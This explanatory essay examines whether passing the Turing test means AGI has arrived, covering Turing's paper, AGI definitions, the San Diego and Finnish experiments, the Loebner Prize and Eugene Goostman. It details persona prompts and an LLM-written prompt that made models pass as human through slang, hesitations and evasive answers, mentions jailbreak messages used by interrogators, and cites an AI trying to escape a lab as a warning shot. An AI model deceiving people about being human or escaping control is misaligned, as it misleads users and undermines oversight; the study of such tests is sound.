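# Whether Passing the Turing Test Would Mean AGI Has Arrived, and Whether Any Public Milestone Can Serve as a Fire Alarm

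## What the Turing test is, what AGI means and what a fire alarm would do

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human, and must say which is the human. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, though definitions differ on how broad, reliable and autonomous it must be. Many people once expected that a machine able to pass the test would be AGI, or close to it. Language models have passed controlled versions of the test since 2025, and researchers still disagree about whether passing is any evidence of AGI.

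If advanced AI is going to be dangerous, governments and companies need to notice in time and act. A second dispute is whether any single milestone, meaning a discrete and publicly visible achievement or event in AI, could lead them to do so.

The two disputes can have different answers, though they are easy to confuse because both are about how to interpret a milestone. A system might match an educated adult at every mental task and harm nobody because its makers confined it well. A system that is excellent at breaking into computer networks and poor at everything else might be dangerous years before anyone builds AGI. A program that beats the world champion at a board game may provide no evidence on either question.

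### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking whether machines can think, but within a paragraph he replaced that question with a game. He thought it absurd to settle the question by how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", because that would amount to taking an opinion poll.

Turing's game is first played by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who has to work out which of the other two is the man and which is the woman. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other players, whom Turing called "witnesses", only as X and Y, and questions them by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although the man can claim to be doing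 the same. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. The usual modern version, in which an interrogator has to tell a machine from a human, follows from that change.

The interrogator may raise any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the winning move in a chess ending. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing didn't comment on the error there, but he explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game well would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

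Turing predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. The machine's win rate (the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human) would then be at least 30%, where pure guessing would give 50%.

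Turing offered these numbers as a prediction about computing around the year 2000, though people often mistake them for the pass mark. He never wrote in the paper that a machine that reached them would have passed. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a study of machines that imitate particular people, makes the same distinction. So does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, which treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings of the test, even though the prediction gives them fixed values.

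A BBC radio discussion broadcast in January 1952 supports the same reading. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, working from the surviving script, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Unless he had changed his mind since 1950, he had two levels of performance in mind, a modest one for about 2000 and a far harder one for 2052 at the earliest.

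Turing set no time limit or number of games for passing the test. Proudfoot's 2024 article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three scoring rules that later writers have read into his work. Some use the figures from his forecast. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. A third group goes back to the game between the man and the woman, and requires the machine to cause as many wrong identifications as the man did. Jack Copeland defends this last reading in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, and it is the closest of the three to the question Turing wrote.

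The choice of mark can change the result. A machine with a win rate of 35% passes if the forecast sets the mark, but fails if the mark is 50%. Under Copeland's reading, the game must also be played with a man and a woman for comparison. The machine passes if the men fool the interrogator in 30% of those games, but not if they do so in 45%.

### What Turing thought a pass would show

Turing offered success in the game as a "criterion" for thinking, not a definition, and said in the 1952 broadcast that he did not want to give a definition. Copeland points to a passage where Turing admits that a machine might do something that should be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. On that account, passing is sufficient to show thinking but not necessary. Copeland compares this to breathing unaided, which shows that someone is alive, though a person on a ventilator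 may be alive too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing more cautiously, and this seems the better way to use the test. On its account, a pass raises the probability that the machine is intelligent, by an amount that depends on the length and number of games and the skill of the human participants. Many long games against a variety of skilled opponents should raise it a lot, while one short game against a careless interrogator should raise it only a little, and later games can reverse that increase.

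Bernardo Gonçalves doubts that Turing had a practical test in mind. His paper *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) presents the game as a thought experiment meant to show that digital computers could be more than fast calculators. In his account, Turing specified an average interrogator because experts who know how a machine works tend to explain its intelligence away, whereas a machine that ordinary people took for human would mark a change in how the public saw machines. Turing predicted such a change, writing that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

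The point about public opinion is persuasive. The claim that Turing had no experiment in mind is harder to reconcile with his paper. He wrote of using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics, and said the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

There is also disagreement over which machines Turing would have admitted to the test. Gonçalves argues that he excluded any machine that engineers had built specifically to win, and cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it produced a result fixed beforehand. Yet in the 1952 broadcast Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. The two statements are consistent if he meant only tricks the machine had learned for itself, but he never made that distinction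 explicitly.

Turing never wrote about AGI, a term that came into use decades after his death. He came closest on the last page of his 1950 paper, where he hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields" and wondered whether to start them on chess or on learning English. He did not say that a machine that won the imitation game could compete in all those fields.

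### Three ways of defining AGI

Most definitions of AGI belong to one of three families.

One family compares the machine with a person across the range of mental abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, describe AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. They took ten broad abilities from it:

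- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving old ones
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these scores are more useful as examples of how the measure works than as a guide to where AI stands now.

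The total score can mislead. A system with perfect marks everywhere except memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to success, but a person who could form no new memories would struggle to hold almost any job. Hendrycks and his co-authors also publish the separate scores, which are more informative.

Other definitions of AGI are based on work. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To meet this definition, a machine has to do better than people who are good enough at the work to earn a living from it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their own definition, which is meant to measure human-level AI, from "economy-level" definitions like this one, and they do not claim that their score predicts automation.

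The remaining family of definitions replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems on both performance and generality. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better), "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman". A chess program can be superhuman but narrow under this scheme. The paper rates ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

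A hypothetical system works only in text and cannot see or hear. It writes, calculates and reasons as well as a good professional, and it can chat for hours without revealing that it is a machine. It forgets everything when a session ends, so its users begin each session with a new written brief. Working from these briefs without supervision, it does most of what office staff do at a keyboard, and does it better.

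This system passes Turing's test under any of the usual scoring rules. It is not AGI by the measure of Hendrycks and his co-authors, because it scores zero on vision, hearing and storing new memories, which limits its total to 70%. Under OpenAI's definition, it is AGI if only desk work counts as work, but probably not if nursing, building and driving count too. The DeepMind scale excludes physical tasks, and an evaluator using it might rate the system competent or even expert. But Morris and her co-authors include learning new skills among the abilities that matter, so another evaluator with a different list of tasks could fairly rate it lower.

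The machine did not change between those verdicts. The example also shows why passing a test of typed conversation, however well run, cannot establish AGI on the first kind of definition. Turing chose the teleprinter to keep bodies and voices out of the game, and an interrogator cannot find out in five minutes of questions what the machine will remember next week.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

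In the debate over AGI, a fire alarm is an event that makes it common knowledge that a danger is near enough to act on, so that acting is no longer embarrassing. The phrase comes from a 2017 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AGI would not have one.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose the members of a committee have each read the same alarming report in private. Each is worried but can't tell whether the others are, and whoever speaks first risks looking foolish. So they all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that there is little to worry about. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If a bell then rings in the committee room, the members may learn almost nothing new about the danger, but they all hear it and see the others hear it, so standing up no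 longer takes courage.

A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful incident, smaller than the feared one, that shows the danger is real. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, on the reference site AISafety.info, warning shots involve damage or misbehaviour, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, while fire alarms involve AI reaching a high level of capability, typically without anyone getting hurt. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning could follow soon after. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, but there was no such wide agreement, so these results were not a fire alarm.

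One event can be both a warning shot and a fire alarm. If an AI system did damage that the whole world saw, people might start to discuss the danger openly. But a warning shot can fail as an alarm if the company keeps it quiet or if everyone blames a careless engineer.

A useful alarm has to leave enough lead time, which is the time between a warning and the danger it warns of. How much is enough depends on the response. A developer can stop a training run in a day, but a legislature may need two years to pass a law, so six months of lead time would be too short for legislation. But nobody can measure an alarm's lead time until the danger arrives.

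An alarm must also be hard to dispute, or people will use up the warning time arguing about whether it really rang. This conflicts with the need for an early warning, because the first signs of a danger are usually ambiguous, and by the time the evidence is beyond argument the danger may be close.

Somebody also has to link the alarm to an action in advance. People leave a building when the bell rings because they have practised leaving and know where to go. Without a drill, they would know about the danger but not act on it. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* summarises a reply to Yudkowsky in which the AI researcher Katja Grace points out that people often stay in their seats even when they have practised.

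Gonçalves writes that the Turing test has served as an early warning. That is a fair description of the 1950 paper, which gave readers half a century's notice of machines that could pass for people in conversation. A machine passing the test would be a much weaker alarm. Turing fixed neither the length of the game nor the score, so people could dispute whether a machine had passed, and he didn't say what anyone should do if one did. He did consider the fear that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, but wrote that the people who felt it needed consolation rather than a refutation.

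## The San Diego experiments in which language models passed

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, were the first to report that a machine had passed a controlled three-party Turing test, in March 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026 and added a replication with longer games.

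### How the games worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at their university, who took part for course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The students averaged 21 years old and the online participants 39. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with the students first, then replicated it with the online participants.

Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator knowingly chatted with one human and one machine on a split screen. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and neither witness could see the other's chat. The software delayed the machine's replies based on message length, so that instant answers didn't give it away. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and typed a reason.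 Interrogators got no feedback between rounds.

After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,023 games. A typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, about four from each side, so interrogators had very little evidence on which to base their verdicts.

Four systems played the machine. The researchers expected two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, to do well. For comparison, they also included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that replies by following hand-written rules.

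Each language model received a basic prompt, which told it that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also contained the rules of the game, recent news, and facts that the human players would all know, such as the pay on Prolific or the current list of psychology courses. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, which told them to write like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it did best in a pilot with five prompts and seven models, so the scores reflect a well-chosen prompt, and an ordinary user's first attempt might do worse.

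The researchers preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses before they collected data, which made it harder to choose a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results. Their main prediction was that interrogators would do no better than chance against the two models with the persona.

### The win rates and what a pass at 50% requires

| Machine witness | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
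|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 74 of its 107 games against students and 111 of its 147 games against online participants, for a total of 185 wins in 254 games, or 72.8%. If every interrogator had guessed at random, the expected number of wins would have been 127, with a standard deviation of √(254 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8. The actual number was 58 higher, a gap of more than seven standard deviations, which luck would almost never produce. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying win rate is about 67% to 78%. Each interrogator met this witness only once, so a few gullible people could not have produced the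 result by being fooled repeatedly.

A pass at 50% is harder to establish. Most experiments look for a difference, and a large enough difference is hard to explain as luck. When a machine passes at 50%, the experimenters have found no difference between it and a person, which statisticians call a null result. The machine may be indistinguishable from a person, but the interrogators may also have clicked at random, or the experimenters may have run too few games to detect a real difference.

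The experiments included ELIZA to rule out random clicking. If the interrogators had been clicking at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games. It won 23%, well below chance in both groups, so the interrogators were trying and the games gave them enough information to recognise a weak machine.

ELIZA's result does not settle whether there were enough games, which matters because a model that wins less than half its games can pass more easily in a smaller experiment. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games against online participants, six fewer than the 38 expected from guessing. The standard deviation is about 4.4, so the shortfall could be luck, and by the preregistered test the online participants could not tell GPT-4.5 from a human even without the persona. If there had been four times as many games and the model had won the same 42%, it would have been 24 wins short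 with a standard deviation of 8.7, and it would have failed.

Jones and Bergen dealt with this by also testing a stronger claim, that the machine would win more than half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona met that standard in both groups, but LLaMa met it only with the online participants. The students chose LLaMa slightly less often than they chose the real person, and the 19-point gap between LLaMa's win rates in the two groups is too large to attribute to chance. LLaMa's overall win rate of 56% therefore averages two different results, and its pass is much less secure than GPT-4.5's.

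The result here also depends on the pass mark. Turing's forecast amounted to a win rate of 30%, which both models exceeded without a persona in the combined figures. ELIZA came within three points of that mark among the online participants.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% was too high for a machine that interrogators could not tell from a person, which would win about 50% of the time. The higher rate means that they detected a difference and misread it. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen accept that in one sense this is a failure of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, so if two real people competed, one might regularly beat the other. That is a fair defence of calling the result a pass. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5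 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Because five minutes may be too short for a fair test, Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered study in which every game lasted the full fifteen minutes. It had 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games. The typical chat had 22 messages instead of eight. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

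GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Interrogators again recognised ELIZA easily and did no better than chance against the two language models. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in five-minute games to GPT-5's 59% in fifteen-minute games doesn't isolate the effect of the extra time, because the model also changed. LLaMa and ELIZA are easier to compare because both played online participants at both lengths. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if time helps the interrogator. In the five-minute study, longer games against LLaMa also produced more correct verdicts. However, the number of messages made no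 difference to accuracy within the fifteen-minute study. Extra time probably helps a little, but tripling it did not bring interrogators' accuracy above 50% against GPT-5 or LLaMa.

### What the interrogators asked

The San Diego interrogators mostly made small talk, whereas Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask for poetry, arithmetic and chess moves. They asked about things like the witness's day or job in 61% of the five-minute games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

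Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had read so far. Few people tried either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models were trained on huge amounts of text in which people describe experiences such as being in love.

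These figures do not prove that jailbreaks or nonsense messages help interrogators identify models, because the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators who would have done well with other questions too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to assign questions to interrogators at random.

Interrogators mostly cited a witness's manner to explain their verdicts. Linguistic style was the most common reason (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), and many reported only a gut feeling. Verdicts were more accurate when the interrogator had noticed how a witness handled questions or that the witness didn't know something. Ignorance had become a sign of being human, so to pass, a language model must leave much of its knowledge out of its answers.

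The students were better interrogators than the online participants. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, but this does not fully explain the difference, because they were also more accurate with nearly every other kind of question. Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from what they had in common with the human witnesses, such as campus lunch spots and current slang. Even so, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 69% of its games against real students.

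### How much of the result came from the persona

The persona made more difference than the choice of model. It raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18. Replacing LLaMa with GPT-4.5 raised the win rate by 17 points with the persona and slightly lowered it without the persona.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5, a language model that can write essays and computer programs, did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s. The test therefore does not measure intelligence alone.

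Part of ELIZA's score came from interrogators who judged it human because it seemed sarcastic or rude. They expected an AI to be polite, like the helpful assistants they already knew, so they were not crediting ELIZA with intelligence. Those assistants did not exist when ELIZA was written, and an interrogator in 1970 would have had no reason to make the same mistake.

Jones and Bergen argue that a pass that depends on a prompt still counts, because every AI system, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is convincing about the pass itself, since the model passed together with its prompt and anyone can combine the two. It is less helpful for judging what the model can do by itself. Bergen makes this distinction himself in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's report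 on the study. He says the models could behave like humans but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

A later experiment in Finland suggests that newer models can work out what the persona prompt should say. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned Turing test to a language model and asked it to suggest a prompt for the machine player, instead of writing a persona themselves. Under the resulting prompt, the player was supposed to seem ordinary instead of clever or helpful. It was to use unfinished sentences, small hesitations, forgotten details and the occasional evasive answer, and to avoid lists and constant friendly approval. ChatGPT 5.2 passed with this prompt and one added instruction about length. The researchers still had to ask for the prompt, but they did not have to know what should be in it.

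Jones and Bergen also consider whether the persona is just a trick. They argue that tricks alone could not be enough, because in every game the machine has to seem more human than a real person. But they underrate how much interrogators relied on style. If slang and missing capital letters make a witness look human, a machine that uses them can beat a person who writes carefully without being better at anything else. Still, style alone could not have been enough, because the machine also had to give sensible replies to whatever a stranger typed, which ELIZA could not do.

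The researchers conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. It measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit their idea of an AI. In UC San Diego's report, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that this was probably not the intelligence Turing had in mind. If the researchers are right, scores can change even when the models don't. Once people learn that chatbots can write slang, slang will stop helping a machine, and a model that passed in 2025 could fail a few years later.

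### Earlier tests and rival results

Before the three-party study, Jones and Bergen ran simpler two-party tests, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. In the first, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and real people to be human in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported rates of 54% for GPT-4, 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA.

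The 2024 paper counted GPT-4's 54% as a pass because interrogators did no better than chance at identifying it as a machine. Yet they called real people human 13 percentage points more often than they called GPT-4 human, so on average they could tell some difference. In a two-party game, 50% is an awkward threshold because a trusting interrogator will call every witness human more often. The three-party game removes this problem because the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so a tendency to trust cannot raise both scores.

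People who only read a conversation have an even harder task, since they cannot ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), researchers gave transcripts of Turing tests to new human judges and to AI models. GPT-4 was judged more human than the people in the transcripts. Most of us read strangers' writing online without questioning them, so this result may matter more for everyday deception than the interactive tests do.

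The largest test by far was an online game. Jannai, Meron and colleagues report in *Human or Not?* (2023) that more than 1.5 million people held over 10 million conversations in its first month. Players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot and then guessed which it was. The bots had invented life stories, used slang and made deliberate mistakes. Players guessed correctly in 68% of games, including 73% of those with a human and 60% of those with a bot. They therefore judged 40% of the bots to be human, 33 points below the rate for actual humans. That gap was only 13 points in the San Diego test of 2024, even though participants there had more than twice as long. The two tests used different models, prompts and people, any of which may have made the bots easier to spot in the game.

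Researchers who followed Turing's instructions more closely got the opposite result from the San Diego study. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) adopted Copeland's reading of the rules, on which the machine's score has to match that of a man who imitates a woman. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators in this study and one other three-party test identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Both studies used older models, which may fully explain the high detection rates, since interrogators in San Diego identified GPT-4o without a persona in 79% of games. The stricter rules may also have contributed, but measuring their effect would require testing a newer model with a good persona under those rules.

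The Finnish study tested whether the San Diego result would hold in another language. Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a great deal from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people each played judge and human respondent at the same time. Judges sent every question to both a person and the model, could ask anything, and had no time limit, so games took 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 correctly identified the model, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

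This is another null result to treat with caution, because there were so few games. Excluding undecided judges, 17 of 33 verdicts were right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of anything from about 35% to 67%. The study also had no ELIZA to check whether the judges were paying attention. Still, there is good evidence that they were not guessing. In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. They were right in 2 of these, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, whereas guessing would have produced roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Colloquial Finnish was an outdated sign of a human, because the model had learned to write colloquially and many of the real people wrote more formally. When judges looked instead for typical features and limits of language models, they were right more often than wrong.

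The software told the model to match the length of the human's answer. This may have helped the model, because it removed a clue that judges could have used. The next experiment shows how large a clue length can be.

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put people and language models in chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked everyone to pick out the humans. The 17 human participants averaged about five words per message, while the models sent far more messages, which were more than three times as long on average. The models were small, available for anyone to download, and much weaker than GPT-4.5.

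Di Maio and his co-authors report that the human judges were 72% accurate, against a chance level of 12.5%. But 12.5% is the chance of labelling a whole room correctly, while the 72% appears to count participants one at a time. A fairer comparison is with a judge who marked everyone as a machine, who would also have scored about 72%. That judge's errors would equal the number of humans present. The real judges made about as many errors, because half of the participants they marked as human were machines. They therefore mistook about as many machines for humans as they correctly identified humans, and adding the humans they missed brings the total to about the number of humans present. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people can still spot machines in a group.

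### Whether expert judges would do better

The main objection to the San Diego result is that untrained judges make the test easy to pass. Students earning course credit and paid online workers have little reason to try hard, and most have never practised detecting a machine. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *large language models pass the turing test*, one contributor argued that nobody should say AI has passed until it has done so under different conditions.

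The fifteen-minute replication shows that the pass did not depend on a five-minute limit. But the interrogators came from the same website as before, with no more training and no reward for being right, so the replication does not show how a skilled judge would do with fifteen minutes. The long games in Finland have the same limitation.

The San Diego experiments arguably followed Turing's rules, since his forecast was about an average interrogator and the interrogators in San Diego were average. But fooling only inattentive people is weaker evidence of a machine's ability than fooling an expert.

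The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about AI helps people detect it. In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, and people who had played more games, were better at detecting them. In the three-party studies, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy in the five-minute or fifteen-minute games, and practice helped only the online participants in the five-minute study. The models may have improved beyond what ordinary familiarity can detect. But participants rated their own knowledge, and few were specialists. The Turing Hotel came closer to testing specialists, since 13 of its 17 human participants worked or studied in computing. They scored 73%, but that figure has the same problem as the overall one.

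Experts in a subject other than AI may have an advantage as judges when the machine claims to share their expertise. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 Turing test among rock climbers in which the model had mastered climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, which climbers know from experience.

Knowing the person being imitated is another kind of expertise. In Wellyanto and colleagues' Individual Turing Test, judges ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from a particular person. The machine's imitations did far better with strangers than with the person's acquaintances, who could generally tell that they were imitations.

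A game that Wellyanto and colleagues ran themselves gave a less clear result. They built a system to impersonate one of the authors, using ten years of that author's messages, and tested it on the author's friends and colleagues. When the system competed with the real author, the judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, they chose the system in 7 of 10. Neither score differs reliably from chance, but with so few rounds, only a very large advantage would have. The rules also kept judges from using their best test, which was to ask about shared memories. Anyone who did so risked losing the prize money, and everyone had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper.

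Jones and Bergen leave the direct test to future work. They propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, rewarding correct answers, and letting interrogators practise with feedback. Their data give some reason to expect this to help, since the most accurate interrogators used methods that are easy to teach. The benefit might not last, because a developer who knew which questions the experts ask could prepare the model for them.

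## How contests, bets and forecasting questions have defined a pass

Judging a claim that a machine has passed the Turing test requires knowing the organisers' rules. One contest allowed about seven minutes of chat on topics such as dry martinis. A bet that runs until 2029 requires 24 hours of interviews, and two more recent proposals replace most of the conversation with paid work.

### The Loebner Prize

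In 1990 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, agreed to fund a yearly Turing test. According to *The Turing Test Today*, he offered $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer whose answers nobody could tell from a human's. He also offered $2,000 and a bronze medal each year for the most humanlike entry, so somebody won a prize every year, however badly the programs did.

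Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, was a referee at the first contest, in Boston in November 1991. He wrote in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the organisers knew no program could pass an unrestricted test, so they changed the rules to give the programs a chance. Each witness talked about a single topic of its choice, and the judges had to avoid "trickery or guile". Ten judges with no special knowledge of computing spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two humans.

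Half the judges took the winning program for a human. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so when the program produced nonsense it seemed to be joking. It relied on stock lines and on repeating the judge's own words with the pronouns switched, as ELIZA had done in the 1960s. Weintraub told Shieber afterwards that he would have unmasked the program by typing gibberish and seeing whether it repeated it later, but the rule against trickery did not allow this. The San Diego interrogators were most often right when they typed something equally strange, so the 1991 rules probably barred the judges from using their best method.

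Three judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, who was talking about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and equipment failures had left exactly two. A judge who took Clay for a machine therefore had to count some program as human to reach two. Shieber thinks this may explain one or two of the eight times a judge took a program for a person.

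If the pass mark is the 30% in Turing's forecast, Weintraub's program passed in 1991 with 50%. But the contest's organiser, Robert Epstein, said there had been little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA.

Shieber traces Weintraub's method to PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote to imitate a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists reading transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, because paranoid patients also evade questions and change the subject. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked this approach by proposing a typewriter connected to nothing as a model of a patient who never responds. Almost any program can pass if its author can choose a character with the same faults as the program.

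Some of the winners agreed. Jason Hutchens, whom *The problem with the Loebner Prize* credits with the winning program of 1996, titled his account of the contest *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*. He thought the test was inadequate because it depends only on fooling people, which can be very easy.

The rules later became harder. By 2018, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, each of four judges questioned one program and one human at a time for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win a silver medal. No program ever did. The last contest, in 2019, did not use judges in their old role. Forecasters on the website Metaculus tried to predict the date of the first silver medal, but Metaculus eventually closed the question as "ambiguous".

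### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and had fooled 10 of 30 judges. *It's That Time of Year Again* (Stern, 2005) had already listed it among the Loebner finalists nine years earlier.

The boy's age and nationality excused his ignorance and poor English, and the program also relied on evasion. Shieber's response, *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), includes a conversation in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. Goostman said it couldn't choose right now and asked Aaronson where he was from. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, then gave the same answer for an ant.

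Shieber rejected Warwick's claim that Goostman had passed because a machine passes only when judges do no better than chance, and Goostman's judges were right about two-thirds of the time. Warwick took his 30% threshold from Turing's forecast, which Shieber reads as a prediction about a much easier test. Shieber adds that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled that prediction decades earlier.

The conversations were also short. Judges had five minutes to hold two chats at once, and one judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated that this allowed only four or five exchanges with each witness. The result was imprecise because there were only 30 judges. The 95% confidence interval for the program's true success rate is roughly 19% to 51%, and Goostman would have missed even the 30% mark if two of the ten judges it fooled had changed their minds.

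Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks little has changed since Goostman. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he calls the test a measure of human gullibility and treats GPT-4.5's slang-using persona in the San Diego study as the same kind of trick. The comparison is only partly fair. Goostman's character served to excuse answers that made no sense, whereas GPT-4.5 could answer ordinary questions and its persona mainly affected its style. Judges also picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person in most of its games, while Goostman failed to convince most of its judges. But Marcus is right that fooling many people for a few minutes does not mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours.

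### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the $20,000 bet. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

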